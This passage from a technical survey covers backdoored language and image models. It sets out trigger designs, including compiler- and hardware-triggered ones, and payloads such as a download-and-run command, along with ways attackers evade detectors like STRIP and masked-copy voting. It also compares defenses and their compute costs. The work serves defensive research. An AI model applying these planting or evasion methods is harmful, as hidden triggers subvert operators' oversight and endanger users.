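The operator could also answer some copies without any history. The attack needs at least two turns, so those copies can't contain the trigger, and a harmful request that makes sense by itself should get a refusal. This wouldn't work for every request, because messages like "now make it shorter" make no sense without the history. Another possible trigger is the number of turns so far, which Zhang and colleagues mention from earlier work. Masking words doesn't change that number, but merging or dropping old turns would.

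### Triggers in compilers and hardware

Part of a trigger can lie outside the text. Operators usually run a model through software that optimizes it for speed. This software reorders some calculations or rounds numbers differently, so the results differ very slightly from the original version's. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, edited models' weights to amplify these differences until later layers could detect which version was running. They then trained the model to produce the payload only if the prompt contained a trigger word and the optimized version was running. Someone who tested the unoptimized model would mostly see normal answers, even with the right trigger word.

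In tests of seven language models on four tasks with two possible answers each, the attack success rate averaged 85% with a common compiler, 62% with a method that reduces the overhead of launching calculations on the graphics processor, and 95% when the software stored numbers in 8 bits.

Masking could still work here because half of the trigger is a word in the prompt. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the ASR without that word was zero. Wang and colleagues didn't test masking, but some of their other results are relevant. For Qwen3-8B, changing the wording of the trigger still gave an ASR of up to 75%, so damaged versions of the word may still activate the backdoor. Moving the trigger further from its usual position cut the ASR to 58%, so deleting words in front of it might weaken the attack slightly.

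They did test random noise, added to the numbers that represent each input token inside the model. The average attack success rate fell from 85% to 47%, but the effect varied widely between models. The rate fell from 92% to 25% for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 79% to 78% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. A vote over many noisy runs would probably widen this gap by lowering the rate for Llama and raising it for Qwen. For Mistral-7B, the noise also lowered accuracy on clean prompts from 100% to 83%.

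A better change is to vary the software as well as the text. If most copies run on the unoptimized version, most should give normal answers even with the trigger word in place. But this loses much of the speed gained from optimization, and an operator who accepts that loss could run the unoptimized model once and skip the vote. An operator who keeps the optimized version should at least test the defense on it, since testing on the unoptimized version would make the defense look better than it is. Repairing the weights through further training on clean examples worked best, cutting the average ASR to 0.6%, although jailbreaking backdoors in *BackdoorLLM* survived such training.

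Hardware, like software, can trigger a backdoor. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers give different labels to the same image on different graphics processors. They moved the boundary between two labels so close to a chosen image that a rounding difference between two processors could change the label. The attack worked in over 94% of attempts for almost every pair of processors. It adds no trigger to the image and affects only the images that the attacker picked.

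Random perturbation should do well against this kind of attack. The backdoor survived noise of up to about 1,000 times the smallest step between representable numbers, but quickly stopped working above that. Masking a word is a far larger change. If an attacker built the same kind of backdoor for one chosen prompt, nearly every masked copy would be a different prompt and so probably wouldn't trigger it. However, Möller and colleagues tested only images. They recommend further training instead, since a single training step on clean data left at most 6% of the backdoors working.

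## Can the pattern of answers across copies reveal a trigger?

The jailbreak defense RA-LLM rejects a prompt if too many of its perturbed copies lead to refusals. Other detectors look for different patterns in the outputs, so they could also reveal payloads unrelated to refusals. As with RA-LLM, if one of these detectors misses a trigger, the model receives it intact.

Such a detector has a false-alarm rate, the share of clean prompts it flags, and a miss rate, the share of triggered prompts it lets through. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 500 clean prompts for every triggered prompt it receives.

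The published detectors flag opposite patterns. STRIP-ViTA and RAP flag prompts whose outputs stay unusually stable when the text changes, while masking-differential prompting (MDP) flags prompts whose outputs change more than usual.

### Stable outputs as the warning sign

A strong trigger can override everything else in a text. In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) poisoned a sentiment classifier so that "cf" made it label reviews positive. When they put "cf" into texts made of random words, the classifier labeled 99.6% of them positive.

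Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, used this property in STRIP-ViTA. It makes N = 100 copies of a text and replaces 70% of the words in each with prominent words from another text. The classifier then gives each label i a probability y_{n,i} for copy n, and the score is the average entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i} y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}$$

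With two labels, a copy's entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain and 1 if it gives both labels equal probability. Replacing so much of a clean text should leave the classifier unsure of its label. If the classifier remains confident, H is low and the operator flags the text.

At a false-alarm rate of 3%, STRIP-ViTA missed 2.05% of triggered film reviews. It missed 3.5% of triggered consumer complaints with one type of small neural network and 0.15% with another. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the three miss rates rose to 7.1%, 19.6% and 6.1%.

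The triggers in these tests were long, with seven words in a 100-word review or ten in a 150-word complaint. When 70% of the words are replaced, at least one of seven trigger words remains in 92% of copies, but all seven remain in only 0.02%. The low miss rates suggest that a few remaining words were enough to activate the backdoor.

A one-word trigger survives in only 30% of the copies, and the others look like copies of a clean text. When Yang and colleagues tested STRIP on BERT classifiers with a single trigger word or sentence, its miss rate ranged from 1% to 88% with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. The MetaBackdoor tests showed that STRIP's copies can also activate a backdoor by changing the length of the text.

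RAP keeps the trigger intact by adding a word instead of replacing any. The operator picks a rare word t̂ and adjusts its internal representation until adding it to clean texts noticeably lowers the probability of the label that an attacker would want, such as "not spam". The score is the size of that drop:

$$\delta = p(x;y)-p(x+\hat t;y)$$

where y is that label. A triggered text should show almost no drop, so the operator flags texts with a small δ. At about 1% false alarms, RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered texts in the sentiment tests and 9.7% in the tests on toxic comments. It requires access to the weights and a small set of clean texts. Yang and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to be just as stable on clean texts, which would remove the difference RAP measures.

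### Changing outputs as the warning sign

MDP relies on masking sometimes hiding the trigger. Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks*, used RoBERTa-large to classify texts by filling in a blank, as in "the movie is ___". The operator also needs a few clean, labeled examples, 16 per class in the main tests. The procedure is:

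1. Record the probabilities k(x) that the model gives to every possible word in the blank.
2. Measure how far these are from the corresponding probabilities a_i for each clean example, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions: $d_i(x)=D_{KL}(k(x)\,\|\,a_i)$.
3. Mask part of the text to get x̂, and calculate $\tau = \text{Kendall}(d(\hat x), d(x))$. This is a rank correlation that measures how far the clean examples keep the same order from nearest to farthest.
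4. Repeat with different masks, and flag the text if τ varies by more than a threshold γ.

At false-alarm rates of about 5% or less, MDP missed between 0% and 11% of triggered texts across 25 combinations of dataset and attack. STRIP missed 60–99% and RAP 19–93%. Xi and colleagues attribute these poor results partly to a shortage of the clean examples that both older methods need for calibration. The comparison therefore doesn't show that stability is always the worse signal.

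MDP also needs access to the full set of word probabilities. A simpler version measured only how much the model's confidence in its chosen label varied, and it missed 10–83% of triggered texts. An operator who sees only labels or finished answers would have even less information.

Xi and colleagues also prove that an attacker faces a trade-off. Suppose a detector's reading takes one value when a one-token trigger is visible and another when masking hides it, with a gap G between them. At mask rate p, the standard deviation of the readings is

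$$G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

In the proof, each copy of an n-token text hides exactly one token, so p = 1/n. The attacker then escapes detection only if the gap G satisfies $G \le \gamma n/\sqrt{n-1}$. A more effective backdoor has a larger gap and is therefore easier to detect. The answers vary most at p = 0.5, where masking hides the trigger in half of the copies.

### One trigger token at two mask rates

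A one-token trigger can produce nearly unanimous or split outputs, depending on the mask rate. With 20 copies and a mask rate of 10%, the trigger survives in about 18 copies, so nearly all the outputs carry the payload. At 60%, it survives in about eight, so about eight outputs carry the payload and 12 do not.

To be useful, the pattern also has to differ from that of a clean prompt. The table compares the trigger with two earlier examples of clean prompts, the review in which any of five words reveals the writer's opinion and the request that needs three particular words. The figures show the share of copies that give the same answer as the full prompt:

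| Prompt | 10% masking | 60% masking |
|---|---|---|
| Any prompt with a one-token trigger | 90% | 40% |
| Clean review, any of five words is enough | 100% | 92% |
| Clean request, all three words needed | 73% | 6% |

Answers to the triggered prompt change more than answers to the review at both mask rates, and the difference is much larger at 60%. They change less than answers to the request at both rates. Which assumption is right therefore depends on whether the trigger survives masking more often than the information the model needs for a normal answer.

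This explains much of the disagreement between the two groups of researchers. STRIP-ViTA replaced most of each text, but at least one word of its long triggers usually survived. MDP was built for clean texts that keep their meaning under masking, and it can adjust the task prompt to make them more stable. A chat model receives both robust and fragile requests, so a single threshold will work badly for some of them.

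The pattern can also help an operator who answers by vote. At 60% masking, a majority of eleven copies delivers the payload of a one-token trigger about 25% of the time. If the operator answers only when at least nine of the eleven agree, the payload gets through 0.6% of the time, and the operator rejects the prompt about 88% of the time. The clean review still gets an answer about 95% of the time, but the request that needs three words almost never gets one.

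At 10% masking, the same rule would deliver the payload 91% of the time, because the copies agree on it. Requiring strong agreement helps only if the mask rate is high enough to break the trigger in most copies.

### Deleting one word at a time

In free text, a detector has to compare whole answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks in Natural Language Generation*, delete each word of the prompt in turn and measure how much the meaning of the output changes:

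$$\text{Score}(x)=\max_i \text{Dis}\big(f(x),f(x\setminus x_i)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the output for the full prompt, x∖x_i is the prompt without its i-th word, and Dis is the difference in meaning, measured by BERTScore, which compares texts using BERT. A high score means that the i-th word had a large effect on the output, as a trigger would.

When the triggers were inserted words, this test caught 97–98% of triggered sentences in two translation tasks and wrongly flagged 2–4% of clean ones. In dialogue it still caught 96%, but it wrongly flagged 21% of clean messages. A chat message can have many good replies, unlike a sentence to be translated, which has roughly one correct meaning. For example, the dialogue model answered "David" to one version of a question about its name and "John" to another that differed only in a contraction.

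A second model that estimates how likely the prompt is, given the reply, largely solved this problem. "David" and "John" both fit the question, so switching between them barely changes the score. False alarms in dialogue fell to 2%, and the method caught 97% of triggers. But the second model needs clean training data for the same task, which the operator of a downloaded chat model may not have.

*Probe Before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested the original deletion method on chat models with jailbreaking backdoors, including versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5-turbo. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the method caught an average of 20–37% of triggered prompts, depending on the test set and how the attacker had planted the backdoor. In individual tests, the share ranged from 0% to 91%. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the method did slightly worse than random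 guessing.

Yi and colleagues point out that the method assumes a trigger of one token. If the trigger is a phrase that still works with a word missing, no single deletion changes the output much. Deleting a word from a harmless chat prompt can also cause a false alarm, because the model may give a different but equally good answer.

Their own detector, BEAT, leaves the user's prompt intact. It starts with a harmful request that the model consistently refuses, attaches the user's prompt to it and checks whether the model still refuses. A clean prompt has little effect, but a jailbreaking trigger usually makes the model comply. In the main tests, BEAT caught every triggered prompt with a 5% false-alarm rate. Like RAP, it works because the trigger dominates the surrounding text. Like RA-LLM, it would probably miss triggers that make the model produce insecure code or advertisements.

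### Finding repeated fragments in code

FreqRank searches the outputs for the payload itself. In *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM*, Borana, Liang and colleagues (2025) create ten versions of each prompt by inserting different pieces of code or text. They then find the strings that several outputs share, keep the ten longest and rank those by how many outputs contain them. A payload's near-identical wording across outputs, which can help it win a similarity vote, makes it easier to find with FreqRank.

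The researchers tested backdoored versions of CodeLlama, CodeGemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, completing and summarizing code. For the first two tasks, the payload was a line that divides by zero in otherwise ordinary code. FreqRank ranked the payload first in 69% of cases and in the top five in 98%. With three versions of each prompt instead of ten, the top-five rate fell to 81%.

The operator can then use the same ranking to find the trigger, by collecting the prompts whose outputs contain the payload and looking for strings they share. In the tests, four prompts were often enough, even when half of them contained no trigger and had produced the payload by accident.

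These detection tests used only prompts that contained the trigger, so they don't measure FreqRank's false-alarm rate. Clean outputs share strings too, such as function names and standard opening lines, so somebody has to decide whether the top-ranked string is malicious. Borana and colleagues also describe an automatic check that extracts a suspected trigger, inserts it into new prompts and searches the outputs for the top-ranked string.

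FreqRank inserts text but leaves the trigger in place. Masking would sometimes remove the trigger, so the payload would appear in fewer outputs, and ordinary strings could rank above it. With a one-token trigger and 60% masking, the payload would appear in about four of ten outputs. A payload that changes its wording each time or removes a line, such as a security check, would also be hard to find.

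### Comparing predicted answers in diffusion models

The word-deletion test has trouble distinguishing a trigger from an ordinary word that the answer depends on. In the earlier question about painkillers, deleting "not" should completely change the answer. UNMASK, a method for masked diffusion models that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, addresses this by also measuring how well each word fits its context.

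UNMASK masks one prompt token at a time. Diffusion models predict every position of an answer at once, so the detector can compare the first predictions without generating a full answer. The influence of token i is

$$\text{Infl}_i=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\in\text{top }K} D_{KL}\big(p^j\,\|\,p^{j,(-i)}\big)$$

where p^j is the prediction for answer position j with the full prompt, and p^{j,(−i)} is the prediction with token i masked. The average covers only the K = 5 positions that change most, since a trigger may affect only part of an answer.

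The second measure, independence, uses two probabilities that the model assigns to the token itself. One, c_i, is its probability given the rest of the prompt, and the other, m_i, is its probability when the whole prompt is masked:

$$\text{Ind}_i=\frac{m_i}{m_i+c_i}$$

Suppose the surrounding question raises the probability of "not" from 1% to 9%. The independence of "not" is then 0.1. If the question lowers a trigger's probability from 0.9% to 0.1%, the trigger's independence is 0.9. UNMASK scores each token by multiplying its independence by its influence on the answer, so the trigger would score nine times as high as "not" if both had equal influence. UNMASK flags the prompt if the highest score exceeds a threshold.

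Across 40 backdoored models, UNMASK caught 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate, compared with 54.8% for the best of seven older methods. In one setting, influence alone did no better than guessing, so the combination mattered. In the eight settings that used the BadDLM attack, STRIP caught at most 7% of triggered prompts and MDP caught between 2% and 49%. These versions were adapted from methods designed for other models, so the results may understate what the originals can do.

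UNMASK also usually identifies the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained the model to give the same predictions with and without the identified trigger, which cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from 95% to 1% and left the average quality of ordinary answers almost unchanged. An operator who can change the weights could therefore use detection to repair the model.

The researchers also tried to avoid detection by training the backdoor to change the first predictions as little as possible. In the one setting tested, this lowered the ASR from 82% to 6%. Triggers made of ordinary words such as "please" didn't help the attacker, but some triggers of several tokens were harder to detect, possibly because masking one token at a time leaves enough of the trigger to activate the backdoor. Most chat models can't run UNMASK directly, because they predict text only from left to right.

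### Backdoors that work less often

An attacker can weaken these signals by making the backdoor less reliable. Riaz and Yu (*Low-ASR Backdoors*, August 2026) start with a strongly backdoored image classifier and train it further on triggered images with their correct labels until the ASR falls into a chosen low range. The trigger then rarely produces the attacker's label, so predictions no longer stay stable in the way STRIP measures. STRIP and three other defenses classified the resulting models as clean.

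Gao and colleagues had argued that an attacker who lowers the attack success rate (ASR) gives up the main advantage of a backdoor. But in Riaz and Yu's newer paper, the attacker keeps a copy of the model, tests many triggered inputs on it and submits only one that works. They also found that optimization needed fewer steps to push triggered images to the attacker's label in these backdoored models than in clean ones, so the backdoor had left a bias even when the trigger alone failed.

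As with partial triggers, the result of a vote depends on whether the backdoor fails at random or only on certain prompts. If each of eleven copies independently has a 10% chance of delivering the payload, a majority will deliver it about 0.03% of the time. If the backdoor instead works reliably on one prompt in ten, the attacker can find those prompts in advance.

The attacker can also run the masking defense on their own copy of the model and keep only the prompts that beat it. This could work well at low mask rates. But at a 60% mask rate, a one-token trigger is missing from 60% of the masked copies on average, whichever prompt the attacker chooses. To win the vote reliably, they would need a prompt that often produces the payload even without the trigger. Lowering the ASR can therefore hide a backdoor from STRIP without helping it against a vote over copies that are masked heavily enough.

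When an innocent user supplies the trigger, the attacker can't choose the prompt. A lower ASR then means fewer victims, and masking may reduce the number further if the backdoor works only with particular surrounding words. Riaz and Yu tested image classifiers and didn't test voting over masked copies, so it's unknown whether low-ASR backdoors in language models depend on the surrounding words.

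## How much more does inference cost?

Inference means running a trained model on a prompt. An operator who runs N perturbed copies of every prompt pays about N times as much for inference, even though few prompts contain a trigger. The user's wait can grow by much less because the copies can run in parallel.

### The cost formula

A language model reads the whole prompt in one pass but writes its answer one token at a time, so a written token costs more than a read one. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck*, therefore charge a separate rate for each. With N copies and a judge or merging step, the total is

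$$C = N\,T\,c_{\text{read}} + N\,A\,c_{\text{write}} + C_{\text{agg}}$$

where T is the number of tokens in the prompt, A is the number in each answer, and C_agg is the cost of judging or merging the answers.

Take a prompt of 500 tokens, an answer of 400 tokens and ten copies, and suppose that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one:

| Procedure | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost relative to one normal answer |
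|---|---|---|---|
| One normal answer | 500 | 400 | 1 |
| Ten copies, judge looks for stock phrases | 5,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Ten copies, a model judges each answer | 9,000 | 4,010 | 11.6 |
| Ten copies, a model merges the answers | 9,000 | 4,400 | 12.4 |
| Ten copies, a model repairs each prompt first | 10,000 | 9,000 | 22 |

The last row applies to self-denoising and to SemanticSmooth, which rewords each copy. Liu and colleagues measured an average of 9.3 seconds per copy with SemanticSmooth and 4.7 seconds with SmoothLLM on A100 and V100 graphics processors (GPUs). An undefended answer took 4.6 seconds.

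Deleting words instead of masking them saves little, because most of the cost comes from generating the answers. If the operator deletes 60% of each prompt, answering ten copies still costs 8.8 times as much as answering the original prompt once. Detectors that delete one word at a time are far more expensive, since a 500-word prompt needs 501 answers.

### Waiting time and shared computation

In tests that Robey and colleagues first published in 2023, increasing the number of copies of each prompt from two to ten added at most about a third to SmoothLLM's running time. With Vicuna on an A100, the time per prompt rose from between 3.5 and 3.7 seconds to about 4.2 seconds. With Llama 2 on an A6000, it rose from 3.3 to about 4.4 seconds. The increase can be this small because a GPU has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token it generates, and one fetch can serve many copies.

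This works only while the GPU has spare capacity. On a busy server, ten copies of one request take the place of nine requests from other users, so the operator has to buy more hardware or make users wait.

The operator may also have to wait for the slowest copy before taking the vote. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of producing an unusually long answer, at least one of ten will do so 65% of the time. The user can't read the answer as it is written, because the operator doesn't yet know which answer will win. At 50 tokens per second, the user waits eight seconds to see the first word of a 400-token answer.

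Servers often save work by storing the results of processing one prompt and reusing them for another that begins the same way. This saves almost no work on masked copies. In a causal model, the internal values for each token depend on all the tokens before it, so the server has to recompute everything from the first masked token onward, even for unmasked tokens. At a mask rate of p, a long prompt has on average (1−p)/p tokens before the first masked one, which is nine when p is 0.1 and one when p is 0.5.

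The copies can still share any fixed instructions that come before the user's text, if the operator trusts those instructions and leaves them unmasked.

### How many votes a proof needs

A certificate needs enough samples to show that the winning label has a large share of the vote over all possible copies. If all n sampled copies agree, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound simplifies to α^{1/n}, where α is the accepted risk of error. To show that the share is above s, the operator needs

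$$n > \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln s}$$

which gives these minimum numbers of unanimous copies:

| Share to prove | α = 5% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 10 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 31 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 66 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 135 |

If ten copies all agree, that is enough to show, with a 0.1% error allowance, that the label has a majority on the prompt as received. Protection against changes to the prompt requires a larger share of the vote. In the earlier example of a 20-word text with six words visible, a certificate against one changed word required more than 80% of the vote, which takes at least 31 copies even if they all agree. If a tenth of the copies disagree, the same certificate takes roughly 150.

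Lou and colleagues used 500 samples for prediction and 1,000 for certification in their classifier defense, CR-UTP. Certifying one sentence took about eight seconds on an RTX 3090 in 2024. The model runs once per sample for each prompt in the ensemble, so 1,000 samples with five prompts took 5,000 runs. This setup certified 58.1% of the texts correctly, compared with 54.5% for 5,000 samples with a single prompt. They suggest 50 to 100 samples for answering without a certificate.

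A classifier produces only a label in each run, but a chat model that writes 400 tokens per answer would have to write 400,000 tokens for 1,000 samples. An operator could instead certify a set of test prompts once, but users would have no certificate for their own prompts.

### Measured overheads

In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) timed several defenses on the 25,000 film reviews in the IMDB test set. An undefended BERT classifier took 75 seconds. Randomized [MASK] took 1,752 seconds, about 23 times as long, and a defense that votes over synonym substitutions took 1,772 seconds. With a model as small as BERT, both defenses still took only about 0.07 seconds per review.

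The most recent figures for chat models come from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, a July 2026 comparison of jailbreak defenses on a server with eight A6000 GPUs. The table gives averages per prompt for Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary chat requests. PriorityGoal is a defense that adds long safety instructions to the prompt:

| Measure | No defense | SmoothLLM | PriorityGoal |
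|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 67 | 404 | 811 |
| Output tokens | 504 | 3,016 | 493 |
| Latency | 12.48 | 75.18 | 12.35 |
| Energy (joules) | 3,005 | 17,883 | 3,092 |

The latencies are presumably in seconds, since that would mean a plausible power draw of about 240 watts. SmoothLLM multiplied all four measures by about six and had a similar effect on the other five models, so the researchers probably used six copies of each prompt. PriorityGoal made the prompt twelve times as long without slowing the answer, which confirms that generating the answer takes most of the time.

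A sixfold increase in latency suggests that the copies ran one after another, unlike in the tests by Robey and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues warn that absolute figures depend on the serving setup, including how many prompts run together. The latency ratio also depends on that setup.

The extra computation didn't buy better answers. With SmoothLLM, Llama's accuracy on the GSM8K math problems fell from 81% to 55%.

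### Saving on copies

RA-LLM needs to generate only about ten tokens per copy, rather than a full answer. With the prices assumed above, 20 copies with 30% of their tokens dropped, plus one full answer to the original prompt, cost 4.2 times as much as a normal answer. Writing all 20 answers in full would raise that to nearly 20 times. Liu and colleagues' formula for RA-LLM assumes full answers, so it overstates the cost. But checking only the opening of an answer would miss an advertisement in the last paragraph or a security flaw in line 30 of a program.

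An operator can also stop once the vote is decided, which takes six matching labels in a vote over eleven copies. The operator can run six copies together and add more only if their labels differ. Most clean prompts would then need six copies instead of eleven, with the same winning label, but a split vote would take longer. Stopping early doesn't work for methods that compare all the answers with each other. It also doesn't work for certificates if the operator keeps checking the lower bound and stops as soon as it is high enough, because repeated checking raises the risk of error above α.

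Very small ensembles can work well. Robey and colleagues found that two copies, each with 10% of characters changed, cut the ASR of GCG's jailbreak strings on Vicuna from 98% to between 14% and 40%, depending on the type of perturbation. SmoothLLM counts a tie as a successful defense, so an attack has to succeed on both copies. With a judge that recognizes the payload and a mask rate of 0.3, two copies would defeat a one-token backdoor trigger 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a majority vote over eleven copies.

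### Alternatives that run the model once

*ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes no copies. It starts from the observation that poisoned training data repeats a fixed payload many times. If 10% of 10,000 examples carry the same payload and training makes three passes, the model trains on the payload 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. The model then tends to write the payload with near certainty.

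As the model writes, ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99 and resets the count to zero at any other token. If the count reaches ten, it stops the answer and flags the prompt.

Answers took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 seconds without it, while answers with three other defenses took 1.35 to 2.42 times as long as undefended ones. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, where the payload was a command that downloads and runs a program, ConfGuard caught an average of 97% to 99% of triggered prompts, depending on the dataset, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 8%. For Qwen2.5-7B, false alarms averaged 19% on one set of questions. Because ConfGuard checks only the output, it also caught backdoors triggered by a writing style, which random masking may leave intact.

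ConfGuard uses less compute but defends against fewer attacks. It may miss jailbreaks, because a jailbroken answer is different for every request and the model has no single text to memorize. It may also miss a planted brand name, which can be shorter than ten tokens. An attacker could also try to evade it by training the model on many wordings of the payload. The tests limited answers to 50 tokens, and longer answers create more chances for false alarms, especially code with standard opening lines. When ConfGuard detects a payload, it has no other answer to give the user.

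Liu and colleagues replace random masks with a learned one. A small language model chooses which prompt tokens to keep, and periods replace the rest. The main model then answers once, in an average of 4.9 seconds instead of 4.6. On Vicuna, the learned mask cut the ASR of GCG from 82.5% to 1.7% and that of PAIR's persuasive prompts from 87.5% to 19.2%. But the small model was trained on jailbreak prompts. An operator facing a backdoor has no triggered prompts to train it on, and it might well keep a trigger such as "Current year: 2024" as useful information.

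Hoang and colleagues add random noise inside the classifier. Their method took 77 seconds on the IMDB test, only two seconds more than using no defense. The noise misleads attackers who send many queries to find which words to change, but someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger and doesn't need to search.

### Using the ensemble only on suspicious prompts

A lightweight detector can select which prompts go to the full ensemble. If the ensemble has ten copies and the detector flags 5% of clean prompts, the average computation is about 1.5 times that of a normal answer. Flagging 20% would raise it to about three times. Because false alarms add computation instead of blocking the user, the operator can tolerate more of them.

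The drawback is that the detector misses some triggers. If it misses 10% of triggered prompts and the vote fails on 3.4% of the rest, the ASR is about 13%, assuming the backdoor always works on an unmasked prompt. Most of those successful attacks come from prompts the detector missed.

### Long reasoning and agents

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. If the working takes 10,000 tokens and the answer takes 400, running ten copies generates 104,000 tokens. Judging only the first tokens no longer helps, because those tokens belong to the working. The operator could limit the working in each copy, but that may lower the quality of the answers.

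An agent calls the model again after every action, so a 30-step task with ten copies needs 300 calls. Processing the input can then take more compute than generating the output. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. An undefended agent can cache its earlier results and process each token once, for a total of 30,000. If the operator draws new masks at every step, each copy has to reprocess the whole history each time, so ten copies process 4.65 million tokens, 155 times as many.

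Keeping each copy's existing masks and masking only new text reduces this to ten times. It can also be safer. If each vote fails 3.4% of the time, as in the earlier example with a two-token trigger, drawing new masks at each of 30 steps gives a trigger in the original request about a 65% chance of making at least one vote fail. With fixed masks, the same copies contain the trigger throughout, so the risk for the whole task stays near 3.4%. But a file name masked in a copy at the start stays masked in that copy for the rest of the task.

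The operator can reduce the number of calls further by voting only on actions that could do serious damage, such as deleting files or sending messages. If three of the 30 steps involve such actions, the task needs 57 calls instead of 300. The other 27 steps run on the unmasked history, so a payload could still cause harm through a step that looks harmless, such as a web search that includes private data.
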